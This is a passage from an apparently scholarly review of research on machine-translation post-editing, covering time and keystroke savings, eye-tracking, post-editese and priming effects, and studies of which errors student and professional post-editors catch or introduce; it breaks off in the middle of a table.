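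### Typing, pausing and reading

The largest and most consistent saving is in typing. In Stasimioti and Sosoni's March 2018 experiment, 12 professional translators translated two short educational texts from English into Greek and post-edited Google's neural machine translations of two others. Average keystrokes per text fell 62 percent with post-editing, from 1,195 to 458, while average time fell about 20 percent, from 9.9 to 7.9 minutes. However, the post-edited texts were harder to read, and they were also longer, so the time saved per word was about 30 percent.

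Green and colleagues used pauses between keystrokes and mouse actions as a sign of thinking. When post-editing a machine draft, translators paused less often, but their pauses were longer and took up a larger share of the total time. The logs also showed that translators mixed reading, typing and revising when they post-edited, instead of doing them in the usual order.

People who type less spend a larger share of their time pausing, so a larger share does not necessarily mean more thinking. Jia, Carl and Wang (2019), in *How does the post-editing of neural machine translation compare with from-scratch translation*, measured total pause time instead. In their English-to-Chinese experiment, post-editing neural drafts reduced total pause time by 2.2 seconds per word for specialised texts and 1.3 seconds for general ones. Krings had found that post-editing took more thought than translating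 from scratch, probably because his participants had to repair much worse drafts.

Eye-tracking shows that some of the saving came from reading the source text less. The Greek translators looked at the source text for an average of 4.4 minutes per text when they translated from scratch and 1.95 minutes when they post-edited, even though the post-edited texts were longer. They looked at the translation for an average of 4.0 minutes when they worked from scratch and 4.7 minutes when they post-edited.

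Some of that drop is harmless, because a post-editor already has a sentence to work with, while a translator working from scratch keeps going back to the original to decide what to write next. But finding many accuracy errors requires comparing the two texts, and post-editors did less of that. Stasimioti and Sosoni did not analyse the quality of the finished texts, so we cannot tell from their data whether post-editors looked at the source text for long enough. The professionals knew a camera was following their eyes and had been told to correct mistranslations and omissions, but they still spent more than twice as long on the translation as on the source text.

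### Specialised and general texts

Jia and colleagues also tested whether the kind of text matters. Their participants were 30 first-year postgraduate translation students in China with no professional post-editing experience. They worked on a patient information leaflet, a dishwasher manual, and promotional brochures for Coca-Cola and Starbucks. For each text, half of the students translated from scratch and the other half post-edited a draft that Google's neural system had produced in May 2017. The groups swapped roles for the next text.

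Post-editing saved more than 3 seconds per word for the leaflet and the manual. It was also faster for the brochures, but not significantly. Specialised texts contain technical terms that a translator working from scratch would have to look up, and their sentences follow more predictable patterns. Jia and colleagues report similar findings from earlier trials with statistical drafts, in which post-editing was consistently faster for specialised texts but results for news and other general texts were mixed.

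Draft quality does not explain the difference. Four raters scored the drafts for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 4, and the Coca-Cola brochure scored 3.03 against 2.76 for the manual. Yet the students seem to have spent longer per word post-editing the brochures than the specialised texts, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Their written reports suggest that they put more work into the style of the general texts. The raters agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would predict, so their scores may be unreliable.

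If the students' reports are right, extra time on a brochure went mostly into polishing the wording. A long editing time may therefore reflect careful checking of the meaning in one document and a search for better phrases in another.

Screen recordings from the experiment also showed that six students had run entire texts through machine translation, although they had been told to translate from scratch. The researchers excluded those tasks. Without the recordings, they would have counted the edited machine output, and the speed at which it was produced, as human translation.

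### Help from language models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports the largest of these trials, in which 300 professional translators completed 1,800 short tasks from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Merali recruited the translators online and assigned them at random to one of 13 language models or to no assistance. Each participant first translated one text without help and then completed five more under the assigned condition. He paid a bonus for every translation that scored at least 6 out of 7 from three experienced graders.

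Translators without a model took 601 seconds per task on average, and those with one took 414 seconds, a saving of 31 percent. The average grade out of 7 was 4.51 without a model and 4.71 with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial therefore found no measurable loss of quality, although a single grade might not reflect a serious accuracy error in an otherwise good text. The trial also differs from ordinary post-editing because translators with a model did not necessarily start from a finished draft.

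More powerful models saved more time. Merali measured power by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the time per task by a further 12.3 percent and raised the grade by 0.25 points. The most powerful model tested was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Later models are much stronger, so the saving is probably larger now, but it cannot grow at the same rate forever if translators still read what they sign.

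*CHORUS* (2026) describes a newer kind of tool that goes beyond a single draft by having several language-model agents assist a professional translator. In a trial with 60 participants, people finished their tasks 33.8 percent faster with the system than with a baseline tool, with a plausible range of about 23 to 43 percent, and reported less effort. Time fell most for literary texts and speeches, but the differences between types of text were not statistically significant. Participants sped up more over successive tasks with CHORUS than with the baseline, which suggests that a short trial may understate the time saved by experienced users. The 33.8 percent is a gain over another tool, so it is not directly comparable with Merali's 31 percent.

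### Differences between translators

The effect on speed varies widely between translators. In the 2013 trial, six of the 16 German translators were faster on average without the suggestions, although the group as a whole was faster with them. In Merali's trial, a tenfold increase in compute cut the time per task by 21.1 percent for translators who had been slower than the median on the first, unaided task, but by only 4.9 percent for the others. Merali calls these groups low-skilled and high-skilled, but the labels are too strong, since a slow translator may be thorough.

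Post-editing experience may also help. The Greek translators who had it averaged 7.1 minutes per post-edited text and those without it averaged 10.4 minutes, but with only 12 participants the difference was not statistically significant. General translation experience mattered less than Daems and colleagues expected. Their students paused for a larger share of the time than the professionals did, but overall the two groups did not differ significantly in time per word or in HTER.

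Translators are also unreliable judges of their own speed. Sarti and colleagues asked their participants to rate the speed of both ways of working on a scale from 1 to 7. Four of the 18 rated post-editing as slower, although the timing data showed gains for every translator. Those who perceived smaller gains tended to complain more about mistranslations, and the researchers suspect that a few especially bad drafts shaped their overall impression. In the Chinese experiment, by contrast, all 30 students believed that post-editing had been faster, even though the time saved on the brochures was too small to be distinguished from chance.

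Although 24 of the Chinese students found post-editing less tiring than translating from scratch, 26 thought their own translations were better than their post-edited ones. Seven said they had sometimes relied too much on the machine and missed its errors.

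## How the draft shapes the finished text

A post-edited text can differ from a translation written from scratch even when neither contains a mistake, because much of its wording comes from the machine draft. The difference is usually too small to see in a single sentence, and researchers have mostly found it by counting words across many pages.

### Priming

A translator working from scratch has to find words for each sentence, while a post-editor has to judge whether the draft's wording is good enough. Several wordings usually would be, so post-editors often keep an acceptable phrase they would not have chosen themselves. Researchers call this influence "priming". It also affects the order of clauses, because a draft that follows the English clause by clause is often grammatical in the other language, and few editors will rebuild a sentence that already works.

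The English phrase "there are" is a simple example. Its most common Italian equivalent is *ci sono*, but a translator can also write *esistono* ("exist") or *si trovano* ("are found"), or recast the sentence. In *Current evidence of post-editese*, Farrell compared how postgraduate translation students in Milan translated the phrase in 2023. He analysed 18 from-scratch translations and 20 post-edited versions of a Wikipedia extract about Slovakia in which it appeared four times. The draft, from the commercial neural system DeepL, contained *ci sono* three times and *vi sono*, a more formal equivalent, once.

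| Italian for "there are" | From-scratch translations | Post-edited texts |
|---|---|---|
| *ci sono* | 50% | 65% |
| *vi sono* | 7% | 24% |
| Anything else | 43% | 11% |

The figure for *vi sono* is the most revealing. If all 20 post-editors had used it exactly where the draft did, it would have made up 25 percent of their renderings. Translators who had not seen the draft rarely used it.

Commercial post-editors usually have instructions to keep as much of the draft as possible, so their texts would stay close to it even without priming. Farrell deliberately gave the students no such instruction and asked for the quality of a published human translation. But he also asked them to work as fast as they could without lowering the quality, which may have discouraged rewording.

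The draft also influences the post-editor's choice of terms. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) summarises a 2016 study in which Čulo and Nitzke compared the terms in machine translations, post-edited texts and from-scratch translations. Terms in the post-edited texts were closer to the machine's than to the human translators', and varied less than the human translators' did. Toral also summarises a 2017 study of professionals, in which Carl and Schaeffer found that post-editing drafts from statistical machine translation led to more literal translations with a less varied vocabulary. These results are consistent with the evidence of priming in the 2013 trial by Green and colleagues.

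### Toral's measures of post-editese

Linguists have known for decades that translations differ statistically from texts written directly in the same language, a difference they call translationese. Post-editese refers to the measurable traits that distinguish post-edited texts from translations done from scratch. Toral looked for three tendencies that earlier researchers had described in translations generally: simplification (plainer and less varied language), normalisation (more standardised language) and interference (traces of the source language's structure).

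He used three existing collections of texts. English into German occurs in two of them, so his five translation directions give six comparisons.

| Dataset | Directions | Text | Type of draft | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taraxü | German–English, English–German, Spanish–German | News | Rule-based and statistical | Light |
| IWSLT | English–German, English–French | Subtitles of talks | Statistical and neural | Light |
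| Microsoft | Chinese–English | News | Neural | Full |

Two of his four measures concern simplification. Lexical variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words:

lexical variety = different words ÷ all words

One measure of vocabulary variety divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. "The patient saw the doctor and the doctor saw the patient" has 11 words but only 5 different ones, so it scores 0.45. "The patient saw the doctor and she examined him" has 9 words, 8 of them different, so it scores 0.89. Long texts score lower because they repeat common words more, so the measure is only useful for comparing versions of the same text.

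Lexical density is the share of words that carry content, as opposed to words such as "the" and "of":

lexical density = (nouns + verbs + adjectives + adverbs) ÷ all words

The third measure compares the length of each translated sentence with its source sentence, in characters:

length difference = |source length − translation length| ÷ source length

Toral takes a small difference in length between the original and the translation as a sign of both interference and normalisation.

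The last measure concerns word order, and here Toral replaced every word with its part of speech. "The red car" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, while the French "la voiture rouge" becomes determiner, noun, adjective. For each language he built a statistical model of the usual sequences from about 100 megabytes of news text. He then calculated each translation's perplexity under two of these models, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts a sequence:

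word-order score = perplexity under the source-language model − perplexity under the target-language model

A translation with a low score has sequences that resemble the source language more, which indicates interference.

The table gives the scores of the post-edited texts relative to the from-scratch translations.

| Comparison | Lexical variety | Lexical density | Length difference | Word-order score |
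|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taraxü, German–English | −2.1% | −1.0% | −38.5% | −13.8% |
| Taraxü, English–German | −1.8% | −2.5% | −33.4% | −11.3% |
| Taraxü, Spanish–German | −1.3% | −4.3% | −25.2% | −8.6% |
| IWSLT, English–German | −3.9% | −3.5% | −3.4% | −6.3% |
| IWSLT, English–French | −1.2% | −1.2% | +6.7% | −2.0% |
| Microsoft, Chinese–English | −4.8% | −0.5% | −9.9% | −3.3% |

All but one of the 24 figures point in the direction Toral expected. The largest, from the Taraxü data, are the least reliable. The Taraxü news stories were originally in Czech, and the human translators worked from the Czech, while the machines worked from German, English or Spanish versions. A translator who never saw the German sentence has no reason to match its length or word order, so this dataset probably exaggerates the interference. In the IWSLT data, the from-scratch translators were volunteers and the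 post-editors were professionals, which could have pushed the results either way.

The Microsoft dataset is the fairest comparison because professionals did both the translation and the post-editing, and the texts were originally Chinese. It had the largest drop in lexical variety of the six comparisons, although the post-editors were told to do full post-editing. Lower lexical variety was also the most consistent result overall, with a statistically significant drop in every comparison except Spanish–German.

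Toral ran the same measures on raw machine output to see whether the traits came from the drafts. For lexical variety, the post-edited texts always fell between the raw output and the from-scratch translations. In the English–German subtitles, for instance, the raw output was 10.9 percent less varied than the from-scratch translation and the post-edited text 3.9 percent less, so the editors had closed about two thirds of the gap. Word order followed the same pattern except in the Chinese data, where the raw output came from a better system than the one used for the post-edited text. Lexical density did not fit the pattern, because the post-edited texts were less dense than the raw output in three of the six comparisons. Priming therefore cannot fully explain that result.

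Better drafts did not remove the effect on vocabulary. The subtitles edited from neural drafts had less varied vocabulary than those edited from statistical drafts, even though the neural systems had scored better on HTER. The neural drafts did lead to more natural word order. Schumacher (2025) later compared students' work from English into French with neural drafts and again found that the post-edited texts were less varied and closer to the source syntax, but lexical density and average sentence length did not differ significantly.

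### Different texts with the same number of errors

Several studies before Toral's found that post-edited texts contained as few errors as from-scratch translations, or fewer. His results do not contradict them, because an error count does not measure variety. A reader using MQM judges one stretch of words at a time. Since *ci sono* is right each time it occurs, the reader marks no error, however many translators have written it. The narrower vocabulary shows only when someone counts word choices across a long text or many translators.

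Readers sometimes notice a difference in style. In a 2009 study by Fiederer and O'Brien, cited by Toral, raters of a software manual in German scored post-edited sentences higher for accuracy and from-scratch sentences higher for style, and they chose the from-scratch version as their favourite 63 percent of the time. A 2015 study by Bowker and Buitrago Ciro is harder to interpret because the post-edited vote was split between two similar texts. Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada chose between four versions of library information, and 42 percent preferred the from-scratch translation, 24 percent the fully post-edited one, 25 percent the lightly post-edited one and 9 percent the raw output. Toral adds the two post-edited versions together and gets 49 percent, slightly ahead of the from-scratch translation. *Translationese and Post-editese* (Daems, De Clercq and Macken, 2017) compares only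 the from-scratch and fully post-edited versions and concludes that readers prefer human translation.

Traces of a draft therefore show, at most, that the writer used one, and not how carefully the writer checked it.

### Studies that found less

Daems and colleagues looked for post-editese and did not find it. They compared 87 from-scratch translations with 87 post-edited versions of eight English newspaper articles. The translations were all in Dutch and about 150 words long. They apparently come from the same sessions as the eye-tracking data in the previous section, so the machine drafts probably came from a statistical system. The two sets did not differ significantly in quality.

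The researchers first tested human readers, mostly translation students. Each of the 174 readers saw pairs of good-quality versions side by side and marked the versions they thought were post-edited. Of the 1,392 labels they gave to individual texts, 697 were correct, about half, as would be expected from guessing.

Software did no better at telling the two kinds of text apart. Daems and colleagues measured 55 features of each text, including word length, lexical variety, sentence structure and the number of connecting words, and trained software on 158 of the texts. The best combination of features they found reached 68 percent accuracy within the training set but only 44 percent on the 16 texts they had held back, because the software had learned chance patterns in the training texts.

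This result is compatible with Toral's. A few percent less variety, averaged over hundreds of sentences, is a real difference, but it would be nearly invisible in a 150-word article, and a test on 16 texts could hardly detect it. The Dutch post-editors also made an average of 52 edits per 100 words, which left less of the draft to detect. Daems and colleagues say the lack of training data may explain the failure.

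Farrell had more success with short texts because he knew which phrase to count, which a client without the draft would not know. In 2018 he could pick out the post-edited versions among six translations by counting *ci sono*. In 2023 the same method was right for 70 to 75 percent of the texts. Farrell attributes the decline to DeepL, whose output had become more varied, while Google Translate still rendered "there are" as *ci sono* all four times.

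Evidence also suggests that editors remove wording that follows the source too literally, a trait of poor translation. For example, a word-for-word French version of "I have other fish to fry" is about frying fish. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) tested the idea that translations become less literal as people draft and revise them. The data covered 54 target languages and included a first human translation of each English segment and a version that a human editor had corrected. The study combined six automatic measures, such as similarity of sentence structure, into one index of literalness.

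The human editors were more likely to change a segment if the first translation was literal, but the correlation was only 0.03. It is statistically reliable because the sample had more than 44,000 segments, yet literalness explains less than a tenth of one percent of the variation in which segments they changed. Their changes made the wording less literal in 44 percent of cases and more literal in 29 percent. The editors were correcting human drafts, which were less literal than the output of nearly all the machine systems in the study. The study therefore shows that editors react to over-literal wording, but does not establish how much of it they would remove from a machine draft.

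Marmonier and colleagues gave the same human drafts to language models for correction. The models changed 87 to 99 percent of the segments, while the human editors changed about half. The models were also more likely to change free, idiomatic wording than literal wording, whereas the human editors were more likely to change literal wording. The models were open-weight, from the Qwen, Olmo and Gemma families, so the strongest current systems may behave differently.

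Other results are mixed within a single study. *What Influences the Features of Post-Editese?* (Castilho, Resende and Mitkov, 2019) compares four post-edited Brazilian Portuguese versions of eight English news texts and three chapters of *Alice in Wonderland* with existing human translations. The drafts came from Google Translate in April 2019. One professional and one student did light post-editing, and another professional and another student did full post-editing.

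Pronouns gave the clearest pattern. English needs "she" or "they" where Portuguese can often leave the pronoun out, because the verb form already indicates the person. The researchers scored each version on a scale where 0 means as many personal pronouns as the English and higher scores mean fewer. These are the scores for the news texts:

| Version | HTER, all texts | Pronoun score, news |
|---|---|---|
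| From-scratch translation | – | 0.61 |
| Raw Google draft | – | 0.49 |
| Professional, light post-editing | 1.7 | 0.48 |
| Student, light post-editing | 1.8 | 0.49 |
| Student, full post-editing | 8.9 | 0.50 |
| Professional, full post-editing | 24.7 | 0.67 |

Only the professional who edited heavily moved away from the draft, going slightly past the human translation. Vocabulary in the news texts was less varied in the human translation (0.47) than in the raw draft and all four edited versions (0.49), the reverse of Toral's finding. Each condition had only one translator and there were no significance tests, so the effect of the instructions cannot be separated from the habits of four people. Still, the conflicting results could be reconciled if, as the study suggests, lightly edited texts resemble their drafts, and whether that makes them plainer than a human translation depends on the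 draft.

### Drafts from language models

*BlAInded by Fluency* (Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 2026) reports a classroom experiment in Belgium on how the draft affects the finished translation. GPT-5 translated a British newspaper editorial into French twice, once with a prompt that simply asked for a translation and once with a prompt that asked for varied words and sentence structures and natural French expressions. In October 2025, twelve master's students were randomly assigned one of the two drafts and did full post-editing on it.

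The drafts differed in lexical variety by 5.6 percent (0.506 and 0.534), and the edited texts still differed by 5.5 percent (averages of 0.503 and 0.530). The students had kept the level of lexical variety in whichever draft they received. The less varied draft was also clearly closer to the English syntax, but after editing this gap had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. The study used only one editorial and six students per draft, but random assignment makes it better evidence of priming than a comparison between post-edited and from-scratch texts, which differ in many other ways. The students with the more idiomatic draft also seemed to make fewer edits and miss more errors.

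Literary translation depends more than most kinds on a writer's choice of words. Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026), in *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, studied Italian versions of 121 segments from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model had produced the drafts, and professional literary translators had edited them. They counted words that an Italian dictionary of emotion terms links to feelings such as fear or joy, and compared the counts with those for the published human translation.

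| Version | Emotion words in raw draft | Emotion words after editing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 718 | 745 |
| GPT-4 | 717 | 728 |
| Mistral | 636 | 731 |

The published translation has 738, so the editors brought all three drafts close to it. They were less successful with the most emotional sentences. The raw drafts matched the published translation's intensity in five or six of these. After editing, the GPT-3.5 draft matched it in eight, the GPT-4 draft in seven and the Mistral draft in only four. Castaldo and colleagues suggest that translators working on the weakest draft were too busy repairing errors to attend to tone. The differences are only one to three sentences, so this explanation is a guess, though one worth testing. The published version is also just one translator's reading of Atwood, and another professional working from scratch would have differed from it too.

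Drafts have the same effect on people who edit in their own language. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to write texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some alone. For the others, they supplied a few details, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini model, and edited it until it sounded like them. The researchers compared the styles of the texts using software trained to place texts by the same author close together.

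Editing moved the drafts about half a standard deviation towards each person's own unassisted writing, and slightly less than that away from the model's style. The edited texts were still 1.4 standard deviations closer to the model's style than to the writer's own. They were also more like other participants' edited texts than like the same person's unassisted writing. People made changes such as replacing "assistance" with "help" and a flowery phrase about a generous spirit with "an amazing man", and they removed em dashes and words they associated with AI, but the parts they left unchanged were similar from one person to the next.

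The participants did not notice this. On average, they rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the software's measurements (0.24). After the study, 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit a draft for this kind of writing, and 20 said they would rather write alone.

Baumler and colleagues note that the software may count features that the writers do not care about. The comparison with each person's own style also relied on only two unassisted texts, on different subjects, which probably made the edited texts look less personal than they were. That problem has less effect on the finding that edited texts varied less from person to person than unassisted ones. Nobody was going to receive these vows and apologies, so the participants may have edited less than they would for a real wedding.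 Still, a signer who sincerely says that an edited text is in their own words may be wrong about how much of it is.

### Who bears the cost

Convergence does little harm where readers want information and consistent terms. A patient leaflet should use the same word for the same device every time, because varying it may confuse readers. Toral acknowledges this tension between variety and consistency, and none of his texts was technical. The narrower terminology that Čulo and Nitzke found could even help in a manual.

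Post-edited literature, advertising and journalism are duller to read and lose some of the author's voice. Farrell recommends that post-editors in such fields ignore the ISO advice to use as much of the machine output as possible. His students worked without that advice and still finished 40 to 48 percent faster than when they translated from scratch, so post-editors can ignore it and still save time.

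Editors whose usage differs from the model's defaults have more to change before a text sounds like them. In the personal-style experiment, participants changed spellings to British conventions and added religious language to eulogies and condolence letters.

The larger harm would be to the language itself. Toral warns that widespread post-editing could leave a language poorer and too strongly influenced by the languages people translate from. His data cannot test this prediction, but part of the mechanism is visible in the drafts. *Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation* (Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove, 2026) compared Dutch translations by four models with human ones. Software could easily separate the human translations from the models' but had more trouble telling the models apart. The models' vocabulary was rich in literary texts but not in news or poetry.

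Shterionov and colleagues explain how machine drafts can make translations more alike even when each draft has a rich vocabulary. A model has learned from millions of writers and can use a wider range of words than any one of them. But if thousands of translators edit its drafts, they all start from the same range, whereas translators working alone would each bring their own. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found a similar pattern when models did the editing. It compared writers' own revisions of 86 essays from 2021 with edits by three language models. The writers had made small changes in many different directions, while the models made large changes that moved all the essays the same way.

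Individual clients have no reason to pay to avoid this, because each document is acceptable by itself. Consistency is usually welcome in technical work, but it also carries a risk. If the machine uses the wrong term for a drug or a legal concept throughout, the repetition makes the term look deliberate, and an editor who accepts it in the first paragraph will probably accept it in the rest.

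## Which errors post-editors notice

A finished text does not show whether the post-editor overlooked an error or noticed it but could not find a better translation. To tell which happened, researchers have to watch post-editors at work, or go through the draft error by error and check how the post-editor handled each one. Many of the people they have studied this way are students, so the results may not apply to professionals.

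### Corrections at the European Commission

The European Commission's translation service has its own neural system, whose drafts go to a post-editor and then to a reviser. Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra (2019), in *Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing*, studied English-to-German translations that the service had produced this way. They had the source texts, raw drafts, and post-edited and revised versions, and they classified the errors with an automatic tool and then in finer detail with MQM.

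Post-editors and revisers most often corrected errors in word choice. When a post-editor corrected a mistranslation, a term or a point of style, the reviser was likely to correct the same type of error in the same sentence. For example, a post-editor might replace a wrong legal term with one that is closer but still not official, and the reviser would then have to insert the official one.

Vardaro and colleagues take this as a sign of priming by the machine's wording. In *Translation Quality and Effort Prediction in Professional Machine Translation Post-Editing* (2019), a short description of the same project, they write of "a certain transitivity" between the system and the post-editors. A simpler explanation, which the documents cannot rule out, is that a sentence packed with legal terms gives both the post-editor and the reviser more terms to correct, whoever or whatever drafted it. Nobody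 can tell how much of the pattern comes from the draft without from-scratch translations of the same sentences. Some of the revisers' corrections may also have reflected preferences rather than errors.

Under either explanation, a correction in these texts was weak evidence that the problem was solved. A client comparing the draft with the post-edited version could tell from a changed term that the post-editor had looked at it, but not whether the new term was right, and the revisers' work suggests that it often wasn't.

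### First fixations and the eye-key span

Vardaro and colleagues then recorded 30 of the Commission's staff translators as they corrected single sentences from the system. Each sentence contained either no error or a single mistranslation, wrong term or fault of style. The errors were real ones that the service's post-editors had corrected. Each participant saw only one version of a sentence, either faulty or correct. Participants had no time limit and knew that the in-house system had produced the text. The project description lists 100 sentences, but Schaeffer's 2022 follow-up, *The impact of translation competence on error recognition of neural MT*, which used the same materials, gives 81 per person.

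An eye tracker and a keystroke logger supplied two measurements for each error. The first fixation is how long the eyes rest on a word when they first land on it. The eye-key span is the time from when the eyes first land on the word to the first keystroke that helps correct it. Suppose a translator looks at a wrong word for 0.3 seconds, starting two seconds into a sentence. She looks at the rest of the sentence and the English original, returns to the word, and presses the delete key at 6.5 seconds. Her first fixation lasted 0.3 seconds, and her eye-key span was 4.5 seconds.

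A reader's first fixation on a word shows whether the word struck them as odd. Schaeffer found that errors clearly affected translators' first fixations, so translators were reacting to errors before they could have checked anything. He describes this reaction as a largely automatic comparison of the word on the screen with the word the reader expected. If he is right, a wrong word that fits the sentence well should cause little or no reaction.

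The eye-key span includes the time a translator spends deciding what to do. Schaeffer treats a longer span as a sign that the translator was less certain about the correction. That is reasonable, but the span also includes any time spent reading the rest of the sentence or checking the source text, so a long one could reflect either doubt or thoroughness.

Schaeffer gave the same sentences to 30 translation students at the University of Mainz. Their average age was 22, against 46 for the Commission's staff. He scored everyone's competence with a questionnaire about their languages and experience, and the score separated the two groups almost perfectly. It made no significant difference to how strongly people reacted to an error in the first fixation. It did make a difference to what happened next:

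| Competence score | After a short first fixation | After a long first fixation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Quick correction | Slow correction |
| Lower | Slow correction | Quick correction |

More competent translators corrected a word quickly if they had barely paused on it, and took longer if it had made them stop. Less competent translators acted quickly only when their first reaction was strong, and hesitated when it was weak. So experience seems to change how translators use their first reaction to a word more than whether they have one.

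This experiment can't show how many errors people miss. Schaeffer assumes that anyone who corrected an error had recognised it, and does not report how many errors went uncorrected. An error that a translator noticed but decided to leave has no eye-key span, because there was no keystroke. The conditions also made errors easier to notice, because participants knew they were looking for mistakes and could spend as long as they liked on each sentence. They saw only one sentence at a time, so the experiment excluded errors that show up only when a reader compares parts of a document, such as a term that changes halfway through.

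### Statistical and neural drafts in a Japanese classroom

Yamada counted missed errors directly. In 2014 he had 43 Japanese university students post-edit a Google translation of a 486-word English Wikipedia extract about Steve Jobs. Google's system was statistical at the time. For *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (2019), he repeated the exercise with 28 similar students and a June 2017 translation of the same extract by Google's neural system. The students were English majors in a practical translation course that spent two or three of its 15 sessions on post-editing. They had a week to do the work at home.

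| | Statistical draft (2014) | Neural draft (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 43 | 27 |
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Major errors corrected, average | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Major errors left, average | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Share of major errors corrected | 77.7% | 68% |

The neural draft led to a better finished text, with fewer than half as many major errors. But the students corrected a smaller share of the errors in it. The neural draft had only ten major errors, so one more correction per student would have closed the gap, and Yamada concludes that the difference in correction rates was not significant. Individual students' rates varied far more, from 40 to 90 percent with the neural draft.

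Yamada's explanation for the lower share is still persuasive because it rests on the types of error. The statistical draft had many untranslated words and errors of syntax and grammar, which a Japanese reader can see without looking at the English. The errors in the neural draft were distributed much like those the students made when they translated from scratch, and mistranslation was the most common. The students were therefore worst at finding the kind of error they were most likely to make themselves. They also said that both drafts saved them similar effort, about a quarter with the statistical draft and a fifth with the neural one, although they changed significantly less of the neural draft.

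Two sentences accounted for about half of the errors that remained after post-editing the neural draft. One was "He was credited in Toy Story (1995) as an executive producer." In the Japanese draft, Jobs became a member, as an executive producer, in *Toy Story*. Students edited this sentence more than average, and some changed the verb to one meaning "invested money". They evidently noticed a problem but could not fix it. In the other sentence, Gil Amelio, then the head of Apple, "turned to" NeXT Computer, the company whose software Apple needed. In the draft he moved to NeXT, as if he had changed jobs. The Japanese was natural, and students edited the sentence less than average. Most overlooked the error, which alone accounted for 38 percent of those remaining.

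Both sentences had also caused the most trouble with the statistical draft, and Yamada attributes this mainly to the students' English. The better draft removed many errors elsewhere, but not where the students misread the source text.

### Errors that editors add

Counting only the errors left in a draft overlooks what editors do to the parts that were already right. In a 2026 classroom study, Mihalache and Varela Salinas, in *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, recorded both. Twenty Spanish undergraduates had ChatGPT-4.5 translate a 127-word German news report on inflation into Spanish, and then had a 45-minute session to correct the result. They could use dictionaries but no other translation system. The researchers compared each student's draft and final version with the German, and coded 132 instances:

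| What happened | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Student corrected an error in the draft | 37 | 28.0% |
| Student left an error in the draft | 23 | 17.4% |
| Student replaced an error with a different error | 7 | 5.3% |
| Student replaced correct wording with an error | 28 | 21.2% |
| Student replaced correct wording with other correct wording | 37 | 28.0% |

The first three rows, 50.8 percent of the instances, cover errors in ChatGPT's draft. The students corrected 37 of those 67 errors (55 percent) and left 30 uncorrected. The researchers coded 109 changes, 65 of them to wording that was already correct. Of those 65 changes, 28 (43 percent) introduced new errors, almost as many as the students left uncorrected.

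Mihalache and Varela Salinas call any unjustified change over-editing, whether or not it does harm. A student who suspects errors in the draft but cannot locate them will change what looks unfamiliar, and in a financial text the correct technical term often looks unfamiliar. The preferential changes most often concerned terminology (16 of 37), and many of the harmful changes did too.

The students missed most of the tense errors, correcting three and leaving nine. German uses one past form for both "prices rose" and "prices have risen", while Spanish news writers choose between two tenses depending on whether the report refers to a particular month or quarter. Both Spanish forms are correct on their own, so even though the students were native speakers, they had to check the verb against the date elsewhere in the article to catch the error.

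All 132 instances come from 12 of the 20 students. The paper describes the other eight students' work as error-free, with every intervention correct and necessary. This is hard to accept because the 12 students' drafts averaged between five and six errors each, and all the drafts came from the same model and prompt. If the eight students' drafts had similar errors, the table should show them as either corrections or omissions. Mihalache and Varela Salinas did not interview these students, and concede that they cannot tell whether the students confidently accepted the draft or did not engage with the task. The researchers also decided alone what counted as an error, and one of them taught the course.

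### Seven categories of edit

Classroom studies like these need a way to sort edits that different teachers can apply consistently. Bodart, Piette and Lefer, in *The Machine Translation Post-Editing Annotation System (MTPEAS)*, propose one with seven categories. The rater marks the errors in the draft before looking at any edited version. For each marked error, the editor's response is one of these:

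- Successful edit: the new wording is right.
- Incomplete edit: the change helps but does not go far enough.
- Unsuccessful edit: the editor replaces the error with another one.
- Missing edit: the error is still there, unchanged.

Where the draft had no error, a change falls into one of three other categories:

- Value-adding edit: the text was acceptable and is now better.
- Unnecessary edit: the text is neither better nor worse.
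- Error-introducing edit: the text was right and is now wrong.

Unlike in HTER, an edit here means a change that makes sense as a unit, even if it involves several words.

The table applies the scheme to an invented discharge sheet from a German hospital. In the draft, "charmless" is a literal translation of *reizlos*, which German doctors use to describe a wound that is not irritated.

| Meaning of the German | Machine draft | Edited text | Category |
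|---|---|---|---|
| The wound is not irritated. | The wound is charmless. | The wound is not irritated. | Successful |
| The swelling has gone down. | The swelling has gone down. | The swelling has gone. | Error-introducing |
| Do not put full weight on the knee for six weeks. | Do not load the knee for six weeks. | Do not put weight on the knee for six weeks. | Incomplete |
| Stop the blood thinner from Monday. | Stop the blood thinner until Monday. | Stop the blood thinner until Monday. | Missing |
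| Remove the stitches on 12 May. | Remove the stitches on 12 May. | Take out the stitches on 12 May. | Unnecessary |
| Ibuprofen as needed for pain. | For pain, ibuprofen according to need. | Ibuprofen as needed for pain. | Value-adding |
| If there is fever, come back at once. | If there is fever, introduce yourself at once. | If there is fever, call at once. | Unsuccessful |

The draft had errors in four of its seven lines. The editor changed six lines, and the edited sheet still has errors in four, though not the same four. The one line the editor left unchanged contains the most dangerous error. A patient would find nothing odd in the English, since the absurd sentence about the wound and the odd one about introducing yourself are gone. The seven categories do not record how serious an error is, whereas Minder and colleagues combined similar labels with MQM severities.

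Bodart and colleagues tried out their scheme on 30 texts by final-year master's students in Belgium, all of whom had taken a compulsory course on machine translation and post-editing. The students had three hours to correct a French draft that DeepL had produced in October 2022 from a legal or a financial text. The raters had marked 50 errors in the legal draft and 49 in the financial one.

| Category | Instances | Share |
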